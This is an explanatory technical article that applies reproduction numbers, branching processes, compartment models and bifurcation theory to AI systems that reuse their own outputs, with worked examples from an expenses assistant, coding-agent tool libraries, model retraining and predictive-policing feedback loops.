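# When a data loop contaminates itself: reproduction numbers and critical thresholds in systems that reuse their own outputs

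## How a loop feeds on its own outputs, and how its reproduction number is counted

Many AI systems keep what they produce. A chat assistant saves notes on earlier conversations, a programming agent saves the small tools it has written, and developers train new language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate more of it) on web pages that older models wrote. A system is a self-admitting loop if its outputs enter the data it later reads or trains on. Such a system can write something false, store it, read it back later with the rest of its stored data, and write it again.

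Some of these errors vanish after a copy or two, while others multiply. Epidemiologists' main tool for telling whether an infection will die out or spread is the reproduction number, and it applies fairly directly to data loops. A loop's reproduction number, R, is the average number of new contaminated items that one contaminated item causes while contamination is still rare. A contaminated item is any record, document, label, tool or message that carries the error. The error dies out if R is below one and can grow if R is above one, though even then it may die out by chance.

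### One pass through the loop

For example, an assistant might answer staff questions at a company and save every answer in a searchable store. An employee asks how long she has to file her travel expenses. The limit is 30 days, but the assistant writes 60, which is the first step of the loop (*produce*). The software then adds the answer to the store (*admit*), where it stays until a person or an automatic clean-up deletes it (*keep*). A few weeks later, a colleague asks about a late hotel bill. A search function finds the stored answers most similar to his question and gives them to the language model along with the question (*read*). The model may repeat the 60 days, or it may get the rule right, perhaps because the same search also found the official policy. If it repeats the error (*copy*), the new answer is saved too, and the store then holds two wrong records instead of one.

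Counting R means following one wrong record through these steps:

$$R = \text{expected readings per item} \times \text{copy probability} \times \text{chance that the copy is kept}$$

The copy probability is the chance that the system reproduces an error it has just read. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calculates R as the product of three factors for coding agents that write their own tools, store them in a library and look them up for later tasks. The factors are the expected number of times per round that a search returns the contaminated tool, the probability that the agent then reproduces the contamination in a new tool, and the fraction of new tools that survive when the library replaces part of its contents. Because the factors multiply, a system that copies almost everything it reads can still have an R well below one if its searches seldom return contaminated items.

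The count of readings has to cover the item's whole stay in the store. If a wrong record comes up in one search a week and stays for five weeks, it is read five times. Suppose the copy probability is 0.3 and 80% of copies survive long enough to matter. Then R = 5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the loop is supercritical, meaning its R is above the critical value of one.

Some errors can't be counted as contaminated records and have to be measured by size. Suppose an operator retrains a spam filter on messages the filter itself has labelled, and the filter overestimates the share of spam by two percentage points. We can track this error by its gain, the factor by which one pass through the loop multiplies a small error. At a gain of 0.8, the two points become 1.6 after one retraining and 1.28 after the next. At 1.2, they become 2.4 and then 2.88. The critical value is again one, but a counted error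 can disappear by chance even when R is above one, whereas an error with a steady gain above one grows however small it starts. If every pass also adds a fresh error of size e and the gain g is below one, the total error settles at e/(1 − g), which at a gain of 0.8 is five times the fresh error.

### The branching process behind R

The mathematics for counts is older than its use in epidemiology. In 1873 Francis Galton asked readers of a London journal what share of surnames would go extinct if every man left a random number of sons, and Henry William Watson worked on the problem with generating functions. Their model is now called the Galton–Watson branching process. Watson's argument had a gap, and according to Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, Steffensen gave the first complete proof decades later. In a data loop, contaminated records correspond to the men and their kept copies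 to the sons.

The process starts from an offspring distribution: the probability $p_0$ that an item leaves no kept copy, $p_1$ that it leaves exactly one, $p_2$ that it leaves two, and so on. The mean of this distribution is R. The number of copies each item leaves follows this distribution, independently of the others. One item therefore leaves R copies on average, those leave an average of R² in total, and after t rounds the expected count is $R^t$. After ten rounds, this is about 6.2 items in the example with R = 1.2, and about 0.1 if R = 0.8.

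Few actual runs match these averages. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions in infectious disease*, calls it a common misconception that an R above one makes an epidemic inevitable. He simulated outbreaks half a million times in populations of 100 and of 1,000. With an R of 2, nearly every outbreak ended up either small or very large. The small outbreaks were about the same size in both populations, because they ended before the population's size could limit them.

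So the extinction probability, α, needs its own calculation. Start with a single contaminated item. Its line dies out if the lines of all its copies die out. With i copies, each acting independently, the chance of that is $\alpha^i$. Averaging over the possible values of i gives

$$\alpha = p_0 + p_1\alpha + p_2\alpha^2 + p_3\alpha^3 + \dots$$

The right-hand side is the generating function of the offspring distribution, evaluated at α. Because the probabilities add up to one, α = 1 is always a solution. When R is above one, there is a second solution below 1, and the extinction probability is the smaller of the two. Computing the chance of extinction round by round shows why. The chance that the line has died out by round zero is 0. Substituting 0 into the right-hand side gives $p_0$, the chance of extinction within one round, and substituting $p_0$ gives the chance of extinction within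 two rounds. The sequence never decreases, and it converges to the smallest solution.

To get numbers, the offspring distribution needs a shape. If the readings arrive at random with a mean of five, and each reading has the same small chance of leaving a kept copy, the number of kept copies follows a Poisson distribution. The equation then becomes

$$\alpha = e^{R(\alpha - 1)}$$

With R = 1.2, the probability that a line has died out is 0.30, 0.43 and 0.51 after the first three rounds. It reaches about 0.65 after ten rounds and levels off near 0.69. A single seed (a contaminated item from outside the loop) therefore has only a 31% chance of starting a line that lasts. With eight seeds, contamination disappears only if all eight lines die out. The probability of that is 0.686⁸, or about 5%, so contamination persists 95% of the time.

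The lines that last are also larger than the average suggests. Miller points out that the expected count of 6.2 after ten rounds includes the lines that have already gone to zero. Among the 35% still alive, the expected count is about 18 (6.2 / 0.35). Anyone who watches only the contaminations that persist will therefore see faster early growth than R implies.

Now lower the copy probability from 0.3 to 0.2 and leave everything else alone. R falls to 0.8 and extinction is certain. The expected total number of contaminated items per seed, counting the seed, is

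$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R} = 5$$

That total varies a lot from seed to seed. With Poisson offspring, 45% of seeds leave no copies, but the standard deviation of the total is 10, twice the mean. A subcritical loop (one with R below one) will occasionally produce several dozen copies of an error before the copying stops, so an operator can't conclude from a burst alone that R is above one. The expected total also climbs steeply near the threshold, from 20 items at R = 0.95 to 100 at R = 0.99. At R = 1, extinction is still certain unless every item leaves exactly one copy, but the expected total is infinite.

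R also doesn't fix the odds of survival by itself. Keep R at 1.2 and vary only how the readings fall:

| How the readings fall, with R = 1.2 throughout | One seed persists | Eight seeds persist |
|---|---|---|
| Every item gets exactly five readings | 38% | 98% |
| Readings vary at random around five (Poisson) | 31% | 95% |
| One reading a week on average, with a constant chance of removal and a mean stay of five weeks | 17% | 77% |

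In the last row, about half of the copying comes from the 20% of items that happen to stay longest, and 45% of items disappear before leaving a kept copy, compared with 30% in the Poisson case. A single stray error is therefore more likely to disappear in an uneven loop like this. But the few lines that do persist tend to be larger, because the mean is the same and fewer lines contribute to it.

### Compartments, and loops with two kinds of host

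The branching process suits the beginning of an outbreak, when infected hosts are few and chance decides. For the later phase epidemiologists turn to compartment models, which sort a population into groups and track how fast members move between them. The usual groups are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered, where recovered hosts can neither catch nor pass on the disease. In the simplest version of the model that Kermack and McKendrick developed in the early twentieth century, with N hosts in all, the equations for the first two groups are

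$$S' = -\frac{aSI}{N}, \qquad I' = \frac{aSI}{N} - \gamma I$$

Here a is the rate at which one infected host infects others when every host around it is susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected hosts recover. While infection is rare, S/N is close to one and the second equation reduces to I′ = (a − γ)I. The infected group grows exactly when the reproduction number, a/γ, is above one. In the expenses example, one reading a week with a copy probability of 0.3 and 80% of copies surviving makes 0.24 kept copies a week. A mean stay of five weeks makes the removal rate 0.2 a week, so the ratio is 0.24/0.2 = 1.2, the same answer as before.

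Brauer suggests starting with a branching process and switching to a compartmental model once enough hosts are infected for averages to be reliable. The compartmental equations also describe what happens above the threshold as susceptible hosts run short, which the next section covers.

It isn't obvious what should count as a host in a data loop. In the expenses example, the susceptible hosts are in effect the answers the assistant has yet to write, because a stored record never "catches" an error after it is written. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, works at a much larger scale and treats whole collections of text as one population and AI models as another. Clean collections and models are susceptible, contaminated ones are infected, and filtered collections and models retrained on clean data are recovered. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, since a filtered collection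 can take in machine-written text again. Wang therefore prefers a variant in which recovered hosts become susceptible again over time. This doesn't change R, because R depends only on what infected hosts do when nearly all other hosts are clean.

A single average is not enough when there are two populations. In malaria, the classic case, humans infect mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect humans, but neither infects its own kind directly. The idea of a threshold also entered epidemiology through malaria. Ronald Ross used a simple compartment model to show that the disease would disappear if the mosquito population fell below a critical level, at a time when most people believed that every mosquito had to be eliminated.

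The standard method for such cases is the next-generation matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the expected number of new infections of type i that one infected host of type j causes over the course of its infection. R, the factor by which infection grows per generation, is the matrix's spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The matrix can be derived from a set of equations by linearising them around the state with no infection, then collecting the terms for new infections in one matrix, F, and the terms for recovery and removal in another, V. The next-generation matrix is then $FV^{-1}$. Each entry is in effect a rate of infection multiplied by an average length of time spent infected.

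Suppose one contaminated document passes its error to 0.1 models on average, and one contaminated model writes 14.4 contaminated documents. Neither type contaminates its own kind, so the matrix has zeros on its diagonal:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 14.4 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \sqrt{14.4 \times 0.1} = 1.2$$

*Petri nets in epidemiology* works out the malaria case and gets the same square root, as does Wang for text collections and models:

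$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\beta_D\,\beta_M}{(\gamma_D + \mu_D)(\gamma_M + \mu_M)}}$$

The subscripts stand for data and models, β for the rates of contamination, γ for the rates of cleaning or retraining, and μ for the rates at which old data and models drop out of use. The reproduction number depends on all of these rates through a single product, so enough cleaning of either the data or the models alone can bring it below one.

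The square root can cause confusion when comparing published values. It appears because R counts one transmission at a time, from document to model or from model to document, and a document needs two transmissions to produce another document. In the example, one contaminated document leads to 1.44 new contaminated documents over the full cycle, which is R squared. *Day-to-Day Population Movement and the Management of Dengue Epidemics* notes that work on diseases with two kinds of host conventionally reports this squared figure. Both figures cross one at the same point, so either shows whether a loop is above its threshold, but the squared figure is larger for any loop that is.

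The matrix also matters when there is only one kind of item but some items are read far more often than others. Suppose 10% of the notes in a store are general ones that searches return constantly, and 90% are narrow ones that searches rarely return. A contaminated general note leaves 1.5 kept copies, all of them general, and a contaminated narrow note leaves 0.3, all narrow. An error that gets into a general note therefore grows by half every round, and the matrix gives the correct reproduction number of 1.5. Averaging over the store gives 0.42 copies per note, which would wrongly class the loop as subcritical. *The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* gives the general rule that simple averaging goes wrong when the hosts that pass on more infections are also more likely, or less likely, to become infected.

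### Where data loops strain the assumptions

All of this assumes that contaminated items act independently, that the supply of clean hosts is unlimited, and that rates stay constant. Each assumption holds only approximately in data loops, and the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction.

Independence fails most plainly in retrieval, where a search returns a fixed number of items, often about five, and near-identical copies compete for those places. Wu and colleagues encountered this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of their six language models. Their estimate of R predicted lasting spread, but the contamination collapsed once they removed the original seeds from the library. They attribute this to the model's contaminated tools matching only a narrow set of tasks and crowding each other out of the search results, so each copy was read far less often than a measurement on isolated items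 had suggested. This kind of crowding makes the estimate of R too high.

Copies can also reinforce each other. A model may doubt the 60-day rule when it reads it in one note but accept it when it reads it in three. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, distinguish behaviour that spreads between people through a single contact from behaviour that needs several reinforcing exposures. In one of their examples, each of ten people joins in once enough others have. If the required numbers run from zero to nine, everyone ends up joining. If five people require zero and five require nine, the average requirement is the same but only five join. If a model copied an error only when the same search returned two contaminated notes, R would be zero for a lone seed, but a cluster of seeds might still contaminate the loop. The calculation for eight seeds above, which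 multiplies eight separate chances of failure, would then be far too optimistic. How often language models need this sort of reinforcement has to be found by experiment, and R as defined here can't measure it.

Clean hosts run out sooner than the size of a store suggests, because the assistant gets only a limited number of questions about expenses. Once most of those searches return a wrong answer, another wrong record adds few new errors. In Miller's simulations with a population of 100 and an R of 2, a noticeable share of transmissions had failed by the third generation for lack of hosts, at least when infected people caused either three infections or none. The branching process applies only to the early rounds of spread, and a small store may have few of them.

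Wang acknowledges that a text collection is contaminated by degrees, but treats it as simply contaminated or not, using a cut-off above which quality measurably suffers. For errors that vary by degree, the gain is often the more natural quantity.

Constant rates are perhaps the hardest assumption to defend over any length of time. As a store grows, the same number of searches is spread over more items, so each item is read less often. Replacing the language model changes the copy probability at once. In an append-only store, records are added but never removed. If a wrong record there is read even once a month forever, its expected lifetime readings have no upper limit, and R is infinite for any copy probability above zero, as long as some copies enter the store. R can be finite in such a store only if old records gradually stop turning up in searches.

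## Why some loops stay slightly contaminated and others are taken over

A "sharp threshold" in a data loop may mean that contamination begins to grow once R passes one, which follows from the definition of R. The term may also mean that a loop past that point ends up almost fully contaminated. That doesn't follow from the definition, because R only describes the early phase, when nearly everything a contaminated item could affect is still clean. The final level of contamination depends on the later phase, when clean items run short and the system starts to read several contaminated items together.

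### Gradual onset

Suppose the company with the travel-expenses assistant keeps one current answer to each of 1,000 questions. From time to time the assistant rewrites an answer, and it may copy an error from a related answer as it does so. Staff correct wrong answers when they notice them, but a corrected answer can go wrong again. This is the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which hosts that recover are immediately susceptible again. If f is the contaminated share, and one unit of time is the average lifetime of a wrong answer, then

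$$f' = Rf(1-f) - f$$

The factor 1 − f is there because copying an error into an answer that is already wrong changes nothing. Each wrong answer therefore causes R(1 − f) new ones before someone corrects it. The share stops changing when this number equals one, which gives

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

The lasting share is 9% at R = 1.1, 50% at R = 2 and 90% at R = 10. A loop just above the threshold stays slightly contaminated and reaches that level slowly. At R = 1.1, a small share takes about seven lifetimes to double.

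Mathematicians call this kind of onset a transcritical bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's steady states as a parameter changes. Here the steady states are f = 0 and f = 1 − 1/R, which meet and swap stability at R = 1. Below R = 1, the second state is a negative share, which is impossible in a real store, and contamination falls to zero. Above R = 1, a clean store is unstable and contamination settles at 1 − 1/R. That share rises continuously from zero as R increases past 1.

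Wang finds the same behaviour in the model of text collections and AI models. Of 200 random parameter settings, the 169 with an R above one each had exactly one contaminated steady state, and the other 31 had none.

In the SIS model, the starting share of contamination affects only how long the loop takes to settle. At R = 1.1, a store that starts 80% contaminated falls to 9%, and one that starts at 1% rises to 9%. At R = 0.9, both end up clean. The clean state is then *globally* stable, meaning that the loop returns to it from any starting share. An R below one by itself establishes only *local* stability, which guarantees a return only after small disturbances. Global stability needs a separate proof, which Nagy and Simon (2018) give for SIS epidemics on a wide class of networks in *Detailed analytic study of the compact pairwise model for SIS epidemic propagation*.

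### Sudden takeover

Now suppose the system rewrites its whole store every round. For each new record it reads three old ones at random and copies whatever the majority of them say. The chance that at least two of the three are contaminated is 3f²(1 − f) + f³, or 3f² − 2f³. If a fraction a of the new records comes from an independent, clean source (the clean inflow), the next contaminated share is

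$$f_{\text{next}} = (1-a)(3f^2 - 2f^3)$$

With no clean inflow, the contaminated share of the store stays the same if it is 0, one half or 1. Only 0 and 1 are stable, so a share that starts below one half falls toward 0 and one that starts above it rises toward 1. A store that starts 45% contaminated falls to 43%, 39% and 34% in the first three rounds and is below 2% after seven. One that starts at 55% is above 98% after seven.

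R is zero in this loop because the two clean records always outvote a lone contaminated one. But a store already 55% contaminated would still move toward 100%.

To see what clean inflow does, set the next share equal to f and divide by f:

$$1 = (1-a)(3f - 2f^2)$$

The expression 3f − 2f² has a maximum of 9/8, at f = 3/4. The equation therefore has a solution only if 1 − a is at least 8/9, so a can be at most 1/9.

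| Clean inflow | Boundary share | Lasting share if the store starts above the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 56% | 94% |
| 10% | 67% | 83% |
| 11.1% (1/9) | 75% | 75% |
| More than 11.1% | none | 0% |

As the clean inflow rises, the boundary and the contaminated state approach each other, meet at a contaminated share of 75% and vanish. This is a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. The contaminated share therefore doesn't shrink towards zero before the contaminated state disappears.

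Dodds and Watts (2005), in *A Generalized Model of Social and Biological Contagion*, found the same fold in a model where people become infected after two exposures in their last three contacts. At the fold, 8/9 of contacts with infected people lead to an exposure and 27/32 of the population is infected, so the share of all contacts that lead to an exposure is again 75%.

Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues (2020), in *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models*, analyse the general rule, in which each member of a network copies the majority of k others while an outside agent pushes members towards one state. Applied to a data loop, their results give a critical clean inflow that rises from 1/9 towards 1/2 as the system reads more records. Reading more records makes a clean store harder to contaminate, but it also makes a contaminated one harder to clean.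 If the system copies a single record, there is no threshold. The contaminated share is multiplied by 1 − a each round, so any clean inflow eventually cleans the store.

The starting share of contamination also affects how much clean inflow is needed to clear a store. A store that is 60% contaminated clears with any clean inflow above 7.4%, while a fully contaminated one needs more than 11.1%. Cleaning can be very slow when the inflow is just past the fold at 11.1%. With an inflow of 12%, a store that starts fully contaminated is still 75% contaminated after 10 rounds and 65% after 20, then falls to about 8% by round 30. Someone who checked at round 20 could easily conclude that the extra clean data wasn't working.

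### When R is below one but contamination persists

Most real loops probably fall between these two models. A language model may sometimes copy an error from one contaminated record and do so more readily when it reads two. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, study this mixture for ideas that spread both between pairs of people and within groups of three. In the notation used here, their averaged equation is

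$$f' = Rf(1-f) + Bf^2(1-f) - f$$

where B is the strength of the extra contagion that occurs when two contaminated contacts act together. If B is at most one, onset is gradual at R = 1, as in the SIS model. If B is larger, a contaminated state already exists at lower values of R, starting at $R = 2\sqrt{B} - B$.

When B = 2.5, a value they simulate, and R = 0.75, the steady states are 0%, 20% and 50%. A store that starts below 20% loses its contamination, and one that starts above 20% settles at 50%, even though R is below one. Their simulations on an artificial network of 2,000 people also depended on the starting share. In the range where both outcomes are possible, a starting share of 1% died out and one of 40% persisted.

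The same equation shows why lowering R back below 1 may not clear the contamination. If R rises slowly in a clean store, stray errors soon die out until R reaches 1, when the contaminated share jumps to 60%. If R then falls, the share is still 57% at R = 0.9, and it collapses only at about R = 0.66, from 37%. Between 0.66 and 1, the outcome depends on the loop's history as well as its current settings, which is called hysteresis. An operator who had let R rise slightly above 1 would have to lower it to about 0.66 to clear the store, or remove enough contaminated records to get below the boundary share.

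That boundary falls as R approaches one. With B = 2.5, it is 26% at R = 0.7, 20% at R = 0.75 and 7% at R = 0.9. The clean state stays locally stable throughout this range, but it takes a smaller disturbance to tip the loop over as R rises.

How strong does the reinforcement have to be? Dodds and Watts give a condition that an experimenter could check directly. Let P₁ be the chance that a new record is contaminated when exactly one of the T records the system reads is contaminated, and P₂ the chance when exactly two are. If each record lasts one round and the contaminated share f is small, the next share is approximately

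$$f_{\text{next}} \approx TP_1 f + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}(P_2 - 2P_1)f^2$$

The first coefficient, TP₁, is R. The second coefficient is positive if two contaminated records together are more than twice as effective at spreading contamination as one. In that case, contamination speeds up as it spreads, and its onset at R = 1 is sudden. For example, suppose a model copies an error 10% of the time after reading it once. Two independent chances would make it copy the error 19% of the time after reading it twice, and onset would be gradual. If it instead copies the error 30% of the time after two readings, onset is sudden.

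This test covers only what happens near R = 1, and the infected share can still jump at a higher R. In one of Dodds and Watts's examples, a fifth of the population needs one exposure in the last twenty contacts to become infected, and the rest need six. As exposure becomes more likely, the infected share climbs smoothly to about a quarter of the population and then jumps to nearly all of it.

The range of R below 1 in which contamination can persist also varies. *Epidemic extinction in a simplicial susceptible-infected-susceptible model* (2023) uses an equation of the same form, but ties the rate of group contagion to the rate of one-to-one contagion. If the group rate is twice the one-to-one rate, contamination can persist only down to R = 0.89. So a loop can have a sudden threshold that matters only in a narrow range of R.

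*Phase transitions for polyadic epidemic and voter models with multiscale groups* (2024) calls gradual onset supercritical and sudden onset subcritical. In that paper, the terms describe the shape of the bifurcation, not whether a particular loop's R is above or below one.

### A steady supply of seeds

Many loops receive new errors all the time, from users, web pages or the model's own mistakes, rather than from the single starting event considered so far. Suppose R is 0.9, each contaminated item lasts one round, and one new seed arrives per round. The average number of contaminated items then settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, by the same formula as for fresh errors in a loop with a gain below one.

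Each line of copies still dies out, but new lines replace the old ones. Epidemiologists call such lines "stuttering chains". *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* uses the term for infections that need repeated introductions from outside to persist.

The supply of seeds blurs the threshold. In the store of 1,000 answers, adding about one seed per average lifetime to the SIS equation gives a lasting level of 9 wrong answers at R = 0.9, 31 at R = 1 and 99 at R = 1.1. Without seeds, the levels would be 0, 0 and 91. With seeds, a plot of wrong answers against R would be a smooth curve with no visible threshold at R = 1.

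Seeds also distort estimates of R based on the totals. At the steady level of ten items, each round has nine copies and one seed, so the number of new contaminated items per old one is exactly 1, although R is 0.9. Aguiar, Bidaurrazaga Van-Dierdonck and colleagues (2021), in *Critical fluctuations in epidemic models explain COVID-19 post-lockdown dynamics*, simulated this effect in a population of two million with a true ratio of 0.9. The momentary reproduction ratio they calculated from the simulated cases hovered around one. They argue that the same thing happened in the Basque Country after its first lockdown, when cases fluctuated around a plateau.

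An investigator who can tell seeds from copies can correct for this, because at a steady level the share of seeds among new items is 1 − R. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* applies this rule to 2014–2016, when 21% of cases were imported, and gets R = 0.79. *Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence* (Paredes, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses virus genomes to separate introductions from local spread in Los Angeles County, and estimates that introductions made up about 20–30% of new mpox cases in 2023–2024. The paper's simulation reproduced the disease's persistence with a median R below one. An earlier version without continuing introductions had predicted that mpox would disappear by March 2023.

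A constant outside supply of contaminated items can't turn a subcritical SIS loop into a supercritical one, but a supply that grows with the contamination can. *Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents* (2013) shows that the supply has to grow in proportion to the number infected, fast enough to make up the difference between R and the threshold of 1. At R = 0.9, this takes one extra seed for every ten contaminated items. Employees who paste the assistant's wrong answers into documents that it later imports would have this effect. Those documents look like outside seeds, but they contain copies of the assistant's own errors, so a count of R should include them.

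Even a constant supply of seeds is dangerous where takeover is sudden. In the mixed model with B = 2.5 and R = 0.75, if seeds contaminate 1% of the clean answers per average lifetime, the store settles at about 6% contamination. If they contaminate 1.2%, there is no low steady state, and contamination climbs to 51%. Stopping the seeds completely then lowers it only to 50%.

### Small stores, and stores that never delete

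These steady levels are averages, and contamination in a small store can differ greatly from them. In the SIS model, the number of contaminated items in a store of N items varies around its lasting level with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{N/R}$. With 100 items and R = 1.1, the level is 9 and the standard deviation is about 10, so contamination will soon reach zero by chance and stay there unless a new seed arrives. With R = 2, the level is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7, so contamination takes an extremely long time to die out by chance.

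The same holds for majority copying. Clean inflow can change any state except a fully clean store, so any finite store eventually becomes fully clean. But Cruciani and colleagues prove that below the critical inflow, a contaminated majority is very likely to last for a number of rounds that grows faster than any power of the store's size. Above the critical inflow, the contaminated majority disappears within a fixed number of rounds, however large the store is.

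Chance matters most near a boundary. In one example, a store of 100 records starts with 45 contaminated and follows the majority-of-three rule without clean inflow. Most runs clear, but roughly one in eight drifts over the boundary and ends in takeover. The final contaminated shares therefore cluster at the two extremes. With 10,000 records and 4,500 contaminated at the start, practically every run clears.

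Two humps don't prove that a threshold is sudden, though. A gradual loop with R above one also produces them if it starts from one or two seeds, much like Miller's simulated outbreaks. This matters for agents that answer from their own notes, because researchers have measured two-humped outcomes in them, which a later section covers. The two explanations differ in how many seeds it takes to remove the lower hump. In a gradual loop with R = 1.2, eight seeds are enough for contamination to persist 95% of the time, in a store of any reasonable size. If takeover is sudden and the boundary is 20%, a store of 100 records needs about 20 seeds and one of 10,000 needs about 2,000.

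In an append-only store, the share of contaminated records can fall but their number cannot. Suppose each new record is written after reading five old ones at random, with a 16% chance of copying an error from each contaminated one. While contamination is rare, a new record's chance of being contaminated is 5 × 0.16 = 0.8 times the contaminated share of the store, so the share declines. But the number of contaminated records keeps growing, roughly in proportion to $N^{0.8}$, where $N$ is the number of records in the store. When the store grows from 1,000 records to a million, the number of contaminated records grows about 250-fold, while their share falls to about a quarter of its earlier value. The share can therefore fall even though R, as derived in the previous section, is infinite for stores that never delete.

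The share's steady states are the same as in a store that replaces its records, but the loop moves towards them more and more slowly, because each new record changes the share less than the one before. Even if every new record were clean, diluting a store from 80% contaminated to 8% would take ten times as many records. (Growth can have costs of its own: a later section describes coding agents whose performance declines as their pool of skills grows.)

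Harris and Topaz also assume that people never stop a harmful behaviour once they have adopted it. In their model, a shock that recruits nobody in the first step never will. In an append-only store, an error that doesn't spread at first can still spread later, because a search can return an old record for the first time years after it was stored.

### Telling the two kinds apart

The tests below work only if the store replaces or corrects its records and each setting is held long enough for the loop to settle. A gradual loop with R close to one settles so slowly that an experimenter who changes the setting too soon could mistake the delay for hysteresis.

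| Test | Gradual onset | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Start the same loop at different contaminated shares | Every run in which contamination survives ends near the same share | Runs below a boundary share clear, and runs above it stay heavily contaminated |
| Repeat one starting condition many times and look for two humps | Two humps appear only with few seeds, and the number needed to remove the lower one hardly depends on store size | Two humps appear near the boundary share, and the number of seeds needed to remove the lower one grows with the store |
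| Raise R past one, then lower it again | The share goes back down the way it came | The share jumps up at one value of R and drops only at a lower one |

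## Models retrained on data that they produced or influenced

When developers retrain a model on data it helped create, its errors usually vary in size, so the useful number is the gain, not R. Researchers have derived conditions under which the gain stays below one, first for models whose predictions change people's behaviour and later for models that generate their own training data.

### Predictions that change what they predict

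A bank that rates a loan applicant as risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on past loans, the model learns partly from the effects of its own predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They study a developer who repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and fits the next model to those data. A model is *performatively stable* if this retraining returns the same model.

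In a simplified version of one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ, and a forecast that leans towards heads by θ raises that probability by εθ. The data then lean towards heads by μ + εθ, which becomes the next forecast, so the gain is ε. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the forecasts go from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248 and settle at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

The forecasts cause a fifth of that final lean. Retraining would never reveal this, because the model is accurate about the coin as it now behaves. A gain below one means the loop settles, but it may settle away from where the data would have been without the model. The forecast with the lowest squared error is even further away, at 0.33, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

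For models with many parameters, the condition uses three quantities:

- The *sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The *smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions, and its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β when the parameters or a data point move by one unit.
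- The *strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A large γ means that the data pin down the best parameters firmly.

If the parameters move by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. The slope of the loss at the old best fit then changes by at most εβ, and because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, the best fit moves by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

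$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

At a ratio of 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold.

Perdomo and colleagues also construct loops that break each assumption and never converge. In one, the loss is a straight line without curvature, and retraining flips the parameter between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weak the feedback is. In another, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 once the forecast reaches one half, so no forecast is stable and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. A loop above its threshold may therefore swing back and forth instead of drifting in one direction.

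These examples show that a ratio above one can prevent convergence, but many loops with such a ratio may still converge. The paper's simulation used 18,357 credit records in which applicants could alter three of ten features to look more creditworthy. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. A variant that took one small step towards the best fit each round also converged when responses were weak, even though none of the response strengths tested met the paper's convergence condition for that method. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) later proved convergence without a convex loss by changing the assumption about how data respond to the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) accordingly treats convergence as no longer guaranteed when an assumption fails.

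The original theorem lets the model influence all the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add a share a of data from a source that the model can't affect. This clean share lowers the bound on the gain to

$$(1-a)\,\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}$$

A loop with a ratio of 1.5 is therefore sure to settle if more than a third of its data are independent. But independent data can change, for example with the seasons or new policies, and then the stable model changes too. Lee and Zrnic show that the total excess loss stays within a fixed multiple of the starting error plus the distance that the stable model moves. Retraining can therefore keep up with slow changes but may permanently lag behind fast ones.

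### Patrols that find crime where they look

Some models also determine where their data come from. A predictive-policing program forecasts crime from past records, the department sends officers where the forecast is high, and the crimes they find become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents one recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime was in neighbourhood A or B. Every day, the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

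When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, so the department learns nothing about crime. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, all patrols eventually go to B, although B would get only 52% of them if they were allocated in proportion to crime.

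Any difference between the two rates, however small, puts one neighbourhood's reproduction number, R, above the critical value and the other's below it. Suppose that old records expire and that almost all the balls in the urn belong to A. On average, each A ball then replaces itself. The department draws a lone B ball as often as any single A ball, but a visit to B finds 1.1 times as many crimes, so the B ball has an R of 1.1. A lone A ball among B balls would have an R of 0.91.

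But the takeover can be extremely slow. If records never expire, the number of A records grows roughly as the number of B records to the power 10/11, so the number of B records has to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of A records to B records halves.

Larger differences and expiring records speed this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in pairs of areas in Oakland, based on estimates of drug use. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing per round. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, proportional patrols would send 56.7% of the force to the busier one, but the simulated department moved towards sending everyone there.

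Reports from residents act as clean inflow because they arrive regardless of where the officer is, and they turn the runaway into a limited distortion. For the same two areas, the paper's formula gives the busier one 60% of patrols if reports and officers' findings carry equal weight, and 78% if reports carry only a tenth of the weight. This calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

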